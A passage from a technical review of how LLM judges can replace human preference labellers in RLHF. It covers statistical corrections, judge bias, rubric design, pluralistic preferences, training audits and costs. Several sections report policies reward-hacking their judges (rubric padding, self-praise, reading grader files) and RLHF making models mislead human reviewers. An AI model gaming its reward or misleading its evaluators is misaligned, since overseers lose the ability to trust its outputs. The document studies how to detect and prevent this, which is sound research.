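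A language model did the labelling here too, so the saving is in model labels. The last row also suggests that these pairs may not need human labels at all. Assuming that the larger model's answer was better, without checking with a judge, gave the best policy under DPO. The assumption worked much less well for reward models and for two other training algorithms. Together, the results suggest leaving obvious pairs to models and using human labels for closer ones, mainly to improve the reward model, though none of these studies tested that division with real annotators.

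### Confident errors and the random check

A serious weakness of routing by uncertainty is that nobody checks the model's confident errors. Suppose a judge labels 100,000 pairs. It makes 4,000 errors on the 10,000 pairs it is unsure about (40%) and 4,500 on the 90,000 it is confident about (5%). Even if people label every unsure pair correctly, more than half of the errors remain.

The remaining errors are also likely to be the more dangerous ones. A judge that consistently favours longer answers will often do so with high confidence, and a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias. RLTHF has the same problem. If GPT-4o had this bias, the reward model would learn it from GPT-4o's labels, and pair A in the example could have the largest gap because its preferred answer is long. If J was a rare case where GPT-4o rightly preferred the shorter answer, the reward model would score the longer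 one much higher, and step 5 would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues show people a sample of the top-ranked pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, and revise the prompt if people often disagree with the labels. On HH-RLHF that is at most about 160 pairs. This check would expose a model that had misunderstood the task, but a 5% error rate would probably pass as good agreement.

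*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a system that accepts a judge's verdict when the judge is confident and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger model. Raising the confidence threshold helps only up to a point, because a judge that is rarely confident makes few confident errors but also leaves few verdicts to accept automatically. Confidence may also be a poor signal, since Lail found that a judge's stated confidence did not predict its actual error.

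Asking other models for a second opinion can also miss a judge's confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 of the most confident errors made by one judge and asked three language models about the same items. Their median verdict repeated the wrong answer on 82 of the 84 items, and on 73 of 84 for another judge. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would also make all the judges appear wrong together. Either way, few of these cases would have reached a human annotator if only disagreements between the models and the judge were sent for review.

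The remedy is to set aside some of the human labelling for a random sample of the pairs that the system would otherwise accept. In the example above, 300 randomly chosen confident pairs would contain about 15 errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues checked the output of their automatic stage in a similar way. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and 92% of those it had flipped. When ordinary reward models did the filtering, agreement was only 69–72% for kept labels and 57–61% for flipped ones. The paper does not give the sample sizes, but the comparison shows why the human check matters, because each filter would have looked equally consistent by its own standard.

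People also make mistakes in these checks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if developers treat human labels as the truth, the error rates they calculate for a judge measure how often it disagrees with the annotator. A second annotator is therefore worth the expense for the most consequential disagreements.

A random sample can also improve the routing. If 12 of the 15 errors favour the longer answer, developers have found a bias that the judge's confidence did not reveal. They can then retrieve similar pairs, as the Skywork team did for its reward model's mistakes, and send them to human annotators even when the judge is confident.

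## Measuring models and judges with a small human sample

After training, developers need to know how good the policy has become. The cheapest way to find out is to have a judge mark thousands of its answers and average the marks. More verdicts make the average more precise but do not remove the judge's biases, so it can still be wrong. A few hundred human labels can measure the error, though this approach saves less human work than one might hope.

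### What a judge's average hides

If a policy answers a share b of questions correctly, a judge with false positive rate FP and false negative rate FN will on average report

judged score = b × (1 − FN) + (1 − b) × FP

With the error rates of Cai and colleagues' language-model verifier (an FP of 33.6% and an FN of 16.2%), a policy that is right half the time would score 59% on average, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 79%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that policies with a true accuracy below FP/(FP + FN), here 67%, look better than they are, and policies above it look worse. The gap between the two policies shrinks from 40 points to 20 because the judged gap is the real gap times J.

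The ranking is still correct if the error rates are the same for every policy, but it can reverse when they vary, as *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows with an example. Suppose a judge's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus ten more. A matches the judge on 95 questions (80 where both are right and 15 where both are wrong), while B matches it on only 90, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B's answers to rank ten leading models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the ranking changed considerably even though the judge was right 79% of the time.

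Developers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but this rate is a poor guide to whether the judge will rank models correctly. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of items, its errors on the other 15% could all favour the same side, so a model's average score could be off by 15 points in either direction. Two models would have to be more than 30 points apart to guarantee the right order. By contrast, a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but erred at random, kept the MMLU ranking almost intact.

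### Correcting the average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general way to correct such averages. The judge scores a large number of items, N, and people also label a small random sample of n. Then

corrected score = judge's average over the N items − (judge's average − people's average, both over the n items)

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − person) / n

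The term in brackets estimates the judge's bias. The first variance term is tiny when N is large, and the second is small when the judge and the people mostly agree.

Suppose a judge compares a new policy's answers with an older model's on 10,000 prompts, and the new policy wins 62% of the comparisons. People label 200 of the same comparisons. They agree with the judge on 85% of them, but the new policy's win rate on these 200 is 5 points lower under the human labels than under the judge's. Subtracting this difference from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 57%.

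Since the net difference is 10 in 200, 20 of the 30 disagreements must be cases that only the judge labelled as wins, and 10 must be the reverse. The variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and dividing by 200 gives 0.00074. The variance of the judge's win rate, 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000, adds only 0.00002. The standard error is the square root of the sum, 0.028, or 2.8 points. The 200 human labels alone would have a variance of 0.57 × 0.43 / 200 = 0.00123 and a standard error of 3.5 points.

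| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | 0.5 | – |
| 200 human labels alone | 57% | 3.5 | 200 |
| Judge, corrected | 57% | 2.8 | about 320 |
| Judge, corrected with the best weight | 57% | 2.5 | about 380 |

The second and fourth rows assume that the judge's average on the labelled sample is also 62%. The judge alone has by far the smallest standard error, but that figure does not account for its bias. Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected score comes from the human sample, so a hundred times as many judge verdicts would lower the standard error only from 2.76 points to 2.72. The bias estimate is uncertain by about 2.7 points either way, so 200 labels are not quite enough to rule out that this judge has no bias.

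The last row of the table uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which adjusts how much the judge counts:

corrected score = people's average + λ × (judge's average over the N items − judge's average over the n items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value in this example is about 0.69. Tuning λ matters most when the judge is poor, because the original method can then do worse than the human labels alone. Here, that would happen if agreement fell below about 75%. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the original method could do worse than the human labels alone even with a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

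Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about how the judge works, but it requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the items the judge scored. Human labels from a routing system can't be used as they are, because routing doesn't pick pairs at random. Developers also can't rewrite the prompt until the judge's scores match the 200 labels and then use the same labels to estimate the judge's bias.

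*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with another correction, DSL, on four datasets of short texts. On average, both beat a small set of expert labels alone. DSL did better overall, but its performance varied more between datasets.

### Why the saving is often at most half

Dorner and colleagues asked how far any such correction could go. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, then even with unlimited verdicts,

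greatest possible gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where a gain of 2 means that each human label does the work of two. The judge's scores can account for a share ρ² of the variation in the true scores, and human labels have to settle the rest. In the worked example ρ² is 0.48, so the 200 labels could never be worth more than about 385. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit when all scores are pass or fail, people label a uniform random sample, and the method doesn't model how errors depend on the prompt.

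The main theorem also assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the gain is at most 2. The assumption fits a new model that is better than any available judge, on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and its judge marks 10 of the 100 answers incorrectly, the judge's usefulness depends on which 10 it gets wrong.

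| The judge's ten mistakes | Agreement | ρ² | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 10 right answers, catches all 10 wrong ones | 90% | 0.44 | 360 |
| Fails 5 right answers, passes 5 wrong ones | 90% | 0.20 | 249 |
| Passes all 10 wrong answers | 90% | 0 | 200 |

Even in the best case, half of the answers that the judge fails are right. The model makes so few mistakes that a judge making just as many cannot isolate them. As the model and the judge both approach perfection, the best-case gain approaches 2 but never reaches it. In the third row, the judge passes everything and so provides no information, although its agreement is still 90%. The gain is especially low in the yes-or-no example, where the model is right wherever the judge is. It cannot exceed 1.125, so 200 labels are worth at most 225.

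The limit held up in tests, and actual gains were often well below it. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the greatest possible gain stayed under 2 except when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, the gain from GPT-4's verdicts came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts helped somewhat, and the gain with Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded 2 when it judged a model 5 points less accurate than itself. All these models are old, but the limit is a mathematical result that doesn't depend on which models were tested.

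The theorem is less directly relevant to preferences because, in a comparison between two models, "how often the evaluated model succeeds" is its win rate, which may be near 50%, and any decent judge agrees with people more often than that. The formula with ρ still applies. If the win rate is 50% and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is 2 × agreement − 1. At 85% agreement, which the MT-Bench judges reached with experts, the gain is 1.96. At 73% it is 1.27, and at 95% it is 5.3. Greatly reducing human labelling of preferences therefore requires a very good judge and people who are consistent enough for a judge to agree with them 95% of the time.

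Dorner and colleagues point out several ways around the limit. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter of the model's mistakes could in principle reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of eight. The factor of two also need not hold if the judge's task is much easier than the model's, as meta-verification assumes. Dividing the questions by subject and correcting each group separately helped less. When Claude judged GPT-4 on MMLU, the possible gain exceeded 2 in only six of the 57 subjects.

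Later work has also looked at ranking candidates rather than estimating a score. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies how to find the best few candidates from a judge's pairwise verdicts. With a Llama judge and a budget of 120, an ordinary method found 50% of the top candidates. Modelling the judge's bias raised this to 61%, and also choosing comparisons to identify the top candidates raised it to 82%. Choosing comparisons this way without modelling the bias barely helped (51%), because it only made the estimate of the wrong ranking more precise.

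### Letting the judge abstain

A developer may care about individual verdicts more than the average, for instance when using them as labels. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets the judge abstain when its confidence is low and uses a human sample to set the threshold. The developer chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.

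1. People label a calibration set of about 500 comparisons, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
2. Starting from a very strict confidence threshold, the method counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the verdicts above it.
3. It computes a 90% upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which allows for bad luck in the sample.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before the upper bound exceeds 15%.

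Suppose 200 verdicts are above a threshold and 20 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 10% and the upper bound is about 13%, which is under the 15% limit, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, 42 of 320 verdicts are wrong. The observed rate of 13% is still under the limit, but the upper bound is about 16%, so the method goes back to the stricter threshold.

The guarantee holds for any confidence measure, but with a bad one the judge has to abstain on most items. GPT-4 Turbo was heavily overconfident, whether Jung and colleagues asked it for its confidence or used the probability it assigned to its verdict. They then tried prompting the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the results. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. When they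 replaced the annotators' preferences with random ones, the gap was only slightly larger, at 0.113. Most of the improvement on that benchmark therefore seems to have come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from simulating real people.

To save money, the full method starts with a small model, Mistral 7B. If Mistral 7B is not confident enough in its judgement, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if GPT-3.5 is not confident enough either. If none of the three is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The table shows the share of comparisons that received a verdict and the share of 1,000 random splits of the data in which agreement met the target.

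| Method | Chat, 85% target: verdicts given | Target met | Summaries, 90% target: verdicts given | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 when its confidence is at least the target | 95.2% | 0.1% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set without the upper bound | 60.9% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, threshold set with the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

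The results in the last row meet the mathematical guarantee, and using the upper bound reduces coverage only slightly. The guarantee also held when the calibration and test sets contained answers from different models. With an 80% target on chat, a chain of three cheap models without GPT-4 still judged 68% of comparisons, at about an eighth of GPT-4's cost.

People disagreed more on the unresolved comparisons, which made up more than a third of the total at the higher targets. They agreed with the majority 82% of the time on these, against 90% on comparisons that received a verdict. A score that leaves out the unresolved comparisons therefore covers only the clearer cases, and Dorner and colleagues warn that this can distort comparisons between models if the judge abstains more often on some models than on others. The score can also be biased even when 85% agreement is guaranteed, because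 the remaining 15% of verdicts could all favour longer answers. Letting the judge abstain is therefore better suited to producing trustworthy labels than to estimating a win rate, for which a developer would do better to correct the average.

### When a model may replace an annotator

Any fixed target for agreement is somewhat arbitrary, because people don't agree perfectly with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses the disagreement among people as the standard. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

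The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it checks whether the model or the omitted person agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. It then tests whether the model does as well as that person, within an allowance for the model's lower cost. The allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model may replace the annotators if it passes against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

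Suppose the model matches the others better on 15 of 100 items, the omitted person does on 20, and they tie on 65. The person is ahead by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.06. The model passes with the allowance for experts, because 0.05 is 2.5 standard errors below 0.2. It fails with the allowance for crowdworkers, because 0.05 is less than one standard error below 0.1. The verdict that a model "may replace" a person therefore depends partly on what people cost, and a model that passes may be slightly worse than the person it replaces.

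Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the task most like preference labelling, where three experts compared two conversations. Results also varied within a dataset. In the skin lesion dataset, every model tested passed on features related to colour but struggled with shape.

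The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which rarely happens in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement within the all-human and mixed panels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model passes if it raises disagreement by less than a tenth, tested at the 5% significance level. For example, if people's agreement is 0.28, their disagreement is 0.72, and the mixed panel's agreement has to be reliably above about 0.21.

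Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 recent models passed the test in 35% of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. About 100 items were usually enough. One image dataset had independent correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

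The results for preferences are harder to interpret. On most of the datasets that compare generated outputs, human agreement was below 0.2, and for synthetic speech it was 0.01. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Below that, a pass may mean only that the human labels contained little consistent information. A model can also pass by following the majority while ignoring a smaller group with different preferences, so they suggest testing each group separately when those differences matter.

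### What a judge's benchmark score predicts

Most benchmarks of judges and reward models report how often the judge picks the answer labelled best. RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, usually presents one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Its developers found that a reward model's score predicted fairly well how useful it was for choosing the best of several answers. The score predicted less reliably how useful the model was for training with PPO, where it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model.

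A score of this kind doesn't reflect the judge's reasons, which rationale consistency is meant to assess. It is also measured on a fixed set of answers rather than on the output of a policy that changes during training. Gupta and Joshi find this second limitation in almost all published error rates for verifiers.

Agreement also counts every mistake equally, while training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare. Plesner and colleagues, whose judges' agreement scores predicted training results poorly, suggest this as one difference between the two measures. Suppose four answers to a medical question all fail to mention a drug interaction. If a judge wrongly credits all four with mentioning it, its four mistakes cancel under GRPO because every reward rises by the same amount. A judge that wrongly credits only one of the answers makes a single mistake, but the policy learns to prefer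 that answer for no good reason. A benchmark score can rule out very weak judges, but to choose among the better ones, developers have to train a policy with each and compare the results.

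## What people still have to do, and what it costs

Models can take over most of the labelling, but people still have to write the standard and decide whose preferences it represents. During training, people also have to check that the policy is getting better at the task and not just getting higher scores from the judge.

### Errors in the standard itself

Replacing a judge helps only if it misapplied the rubric. If the rubric is bad, even a judge that applies it correctly can give wrong verdicts.

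Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the judge model's mistakes separately from the rubric's in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers against the same rubrics to reveal the judge's mistakes. To reveal mistakes in the rubric, the same three models compared answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

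GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, training on the medical rubrics made the answers worse overall. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

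The rubrics are the likely cause. Criteria for including something in an answer carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for being correct or avoiding a fault carried 8.6%, so a policy can collect most of the points by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not rebalance a rubric and train again. The judges that preferred the original model were also language models, so people might still have liked the longer answers.

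Adding up the points can also give a worse answer the higher score. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of five easier criteria. An answer that mentions the ambulance and meets one easy criterion scores 7 out of 15. An answer that omits the ambulance but meets all the easy criteria scores 10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy learns to give up an important criterion for several easy ones, and considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. Someone has to know which criteria belong together, and in medicine that takes a clinician or a good substitute for one.

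In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much human knowledge a rubric needs. They trained policies on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
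| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9 |

Models wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones, provided they could see a good answer first. The limiting factor therefore seems to be knowledge of what a good answer contains, which a person can supply without writing criteria. A stronger model may also write the reference answers, so people don't always have to. One weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the policies in the main comparisons.

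### Whose preferences count

Preference labels depend on who gives them. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

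The difference between crowd and expert labels hardly matters for a short ranking. Six models came out in the same order under both sets of labels, though Jha estimates that at least one model would change places in 86% of ten-model rankings. The difference matters more for training, which uses each label separately. It also affects how developers should interpret a judge's rate of agreement with humans. Three open models that Jha tested as judges all agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, so a developer can raise a judge's agreement rate by hiring crowd workers instead of experts.

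A common response is to drop contested pairs, and there is a reasonable case for it. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliable each MultiPref annotator was and used this to infer a "true" preference for each pair. Their method classed 29.0% of pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% for a simple vote, and left the ties out of training. With DPO, Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the other combinations they tried also improved.

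However, models grade both benchmarks, so the gains do not show whether the policy became worse for people whose preferences were overruled. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, so it would treat someone who regularly disagrees with the majority because of their background much like someone who is careless.

Items that annotators disagree on can also be the ones that define the standard. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts in a hate-speech dataset. For 42.6% of the contested posts in its test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. A model trained without such posts would learn little about how people distinguish the two.

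In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a benefit from keeping disagreement between raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, although this counts a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as disagreement. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues' result, because the two teams measured different outcomes. Disagreement about gender may also reflect people's values more often than disagreement about general helpfulness does.

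The acceptance rates in *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) are weak evidence for hidden agreement. Twenty Malaysians accepted or rejected answers to locally relevant prompts, with three people judging three answers to each. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted each of at least two answers, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most people found acceptable. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting at random at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. Someone asked when Malaysia became independent can sensibly answer 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when the present federation was formed.

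Training can exaggerate a majority preference even when developers keep every vote. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the best policy under the usual KL penalty with weight β = 0.1 makes A about 58 times as likely as B, so a 60–40 split among people becomes roughly 98–2 in the policy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward functions, so that the share that score A higher matches the share of people who prefer A. Developers then have several policies, and someone must decide which users get which one.

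People also cannot choose an answer that nobody shows them, so hiring a more varied group of annotators cannot make up for a lack of variety in the answers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found much more variety in their preferences than in the answers of 21 language models. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

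### Auditing a policy while it trains

A judge's error rate can change as the policy changes, so people have to audit the judge during training as well as before it. In a sound audit, they grade the current policy's new answers to prompts kept out of training, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developers also decide in advance when they will stop training. For example, they might have people grade 200 new answers at regular intervals, and pause if the judge's average score rises twice in a row while the human average does not. With samples this small, a drop of a few points can be due to chance, so the audit would catch a collapse sooner than a slow decline.

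Researchers usually replace the human with a stronger model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge used in training and a stronger model from a different family both grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps. A growing gap between their scores suggests reward hacking, though the stronger judge "is not ground truth", according to the paper.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three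 reference models scored the policy highest. The signal would be less useful with a bad rubric, because a policy that had absorbed the rubric's faults would also have a small gap.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that searches training logs for reward hacking. To test it, they added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They could then calculate roughly when each policy began to exploit the bias. They gave the agent only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, and narrowed down when it became common.

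On six runs, the estimates from the best version of the agent were all within six steps of the range the researchers had calculated. A simpler monitor, which read samples from fixed points in training, missed the hacking in three of the six. The agent cost about five cents per run.

People still have to devise a fix, because the agent doesn't propose one. They also have to check its diagnosis, which can be wrong even when the agent correctly identifies when the hacking started. In one run, the judge gave a bonus for warm closing phrases. The agent placed the start of the hacking at step 75, close to the reference of 68, but described the problem as padding with commentary. Each run had only one added bias, and most of the biases left obvious traces in the text. All six runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

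The same experiments show why an ordinary benchmark is a poor replacement for an audit. One policy learned to praise its own answers, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, higher than the 8.5 of a policy trained without the added bias, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen the policy that praised itself.

Audits can stop hacking as well as detect it, and targeted checks do this better than random ones. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used a strong verifier to recheck some of the answers that a weak one had passed. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first brought hacking on programming problems close to zero within about ten steps. Checking groups in random order left hacking at 36–52% late in training and used about twice as many labels. A likely reason is that GRPO gives each pass more credit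 when fewer answers in its group pass. In a group of eight, a single pass gets a credit of 2.65, whereas each of seven passes gets only 0.38, so an undeserved pass does the most damage where passes are rare. A developer needs the random sample to estimate how common errors are, and the targeted checks to correct the ones that matter most.

Recent developer reports describe frequent audits of this kind, mainly for agents that use tools and write code. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reviewing the agents' work regularly throughout training and using the findings to repair the training tasks. A grader also sets the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2%, not counting any the grader missed.

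*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. The developers look for signs such as attempts to read the grader's files, or many sessions with the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns points. They also reconstruct the three best pieces of work in each of 147 training environments to see what each one does, and they confirm every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. This kind of audit is possible because the logs record the cheating, whereas a policy that learns to flatter a judge of essays leaves no comparable record.

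### Can people check the work unaided?

Human audits help only if people can spot errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the answers were more convincing but no more accurate. People's false positive rate rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming tasks. Human auditors under similar time pressure could therefore approve the same bad answers as the judge.

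Human reviewers can do better with help from a model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code for human reviewers. It caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with CriticGPT did the meta-verification, and they caught about as many bugs as the model alone while reporting fewer invented ones.

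More recent results are similar. In the 2025 Skywork project, annotators improved the reward model far more with help from search engines and language models. People can also be consistent once they know what to look for. When five members of Wang, Hao and colleagues' team checked 120 answers for a predefined shortcut, pairs of them agreed on 85% of the labels on average. This does not show that they would have noticed the shortcut without the definition.

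Reviewers may simply adopt the model's opinion. As a precaution, they can record their verdicts on part of the sample before they see the model's notes. If their verdicts then move towards the model's where the model is wrong, the notes are misleading them.

### An illustrative budget

The budget below compares two ways of labelling 100,000 preference pairs. The hours and wages are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not market prices.

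Full human labelling takes six minutes per pair, or 10,000 hours. The mixed scheme uses a judge for most pairs and people for four jobs:

- Experts spend 200 hours writing and testing the rubric.
- Experts grade 3,000 of the judge's verdicts and reasons, at 12 minutes each, to train a meta-verifier.
- People label 7% of the pairs, close to the share in RLTHF, at 12 minutes each because these pairs are harder.
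- Two experts separately check each of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, at six minutes per check.

The judge grades each of the 200,000 answers once, at $133.20 per 1,000, the rate Plesner and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 4.6. In the first two cost columns, ordinary annotators at $20 an hour do both the full labelling and the routed labels. In the last column, the subject is so specialised that experts have to do all the labelling.

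| Work | Hours | Experts at $50 | Experts at $150 | Experts only, at $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 200 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Grading the judge's reasons | 600 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Routed labels | 1,400 | $28,000 | $28,000 | $210,000 |
| Random audit | 200 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Judge | – | $26,640 | $26,640 | $26,640 |
| **Mixed scheme** | 2,400 | **$104,640** | **$204,640** | **$386,640** |
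| **Full human labelling** | 10,000 | **$200,000** | **$200,000** | **$1,500,000** |

If ordinary annotators can provide the routed labels, grading the judge's reasons becomes the largest cost as experts become more expensive, and the mixed scheme stops saving money when experts cost about $145 an hour. If every label needs an expert, the routed labels are the largest cost, and the scheme costs about a quarter as much as full labelling. In that case, people label only 7% of the pairs, but the human work takes 24% of the original hours.

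The rubric, the expert grading and the audit need not grow with the dataset, so the mixed scheme's cost per pair can fall as the dataset gets larger. For a million pairs, with experts at $150 and ordinary annotators doing the routed labels, the mixed scheme would cost about $696,000, including $266,400 for the judge, compared with $2 million for full labelling.

Repeated checking can make the judge the largest cost. Sixteen passes over the original 100,000 pairs would cost about $426,000 with Claude Opus 4.6, but $1,440 at the price Plesner and colleagues report for Gemma 4 26B. The savings therefore depend on whether a cheap judge is good enough, and testing that requires some of the expert work in the table.

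### How close to zero can human labels get?

In domains where a program can check the result, training may come very close to needing no human labels. LeanPRM labelled 152,000 proof steps without human annotation, and policies trained with JURY-RL did about as well as those trained with an answer key. A person can help more by fixing a test than by labelling a single answer, because the fix improves every reward that depends on the test.

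People still have to check the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to repair a benchmark were defective and rejected the correct solution. Formal proof has a similar weakness. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. Checking tests and formal statements takes skill, but it is far less work than labelling every answer.

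When human judgment is the standard, a model's label is a prediction of what people would say. This prediction can be excellent, and for a single pair it may be more useful than one tired annotator's opinion. But tastes change, the models being trained produce new kinds of answers, and different groups want different things. Only new human judgments can show that the prediction is no longer accurate.

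Developers can make these judgments more useful by recording who gave each one. Jha considered four preference datasets and could compare groups of annotators in only two. In the third, only one person judged each conversation, and the fourth was released with only combined scores, so nobody can use either to measure how much the choice of annotators affected the labels.
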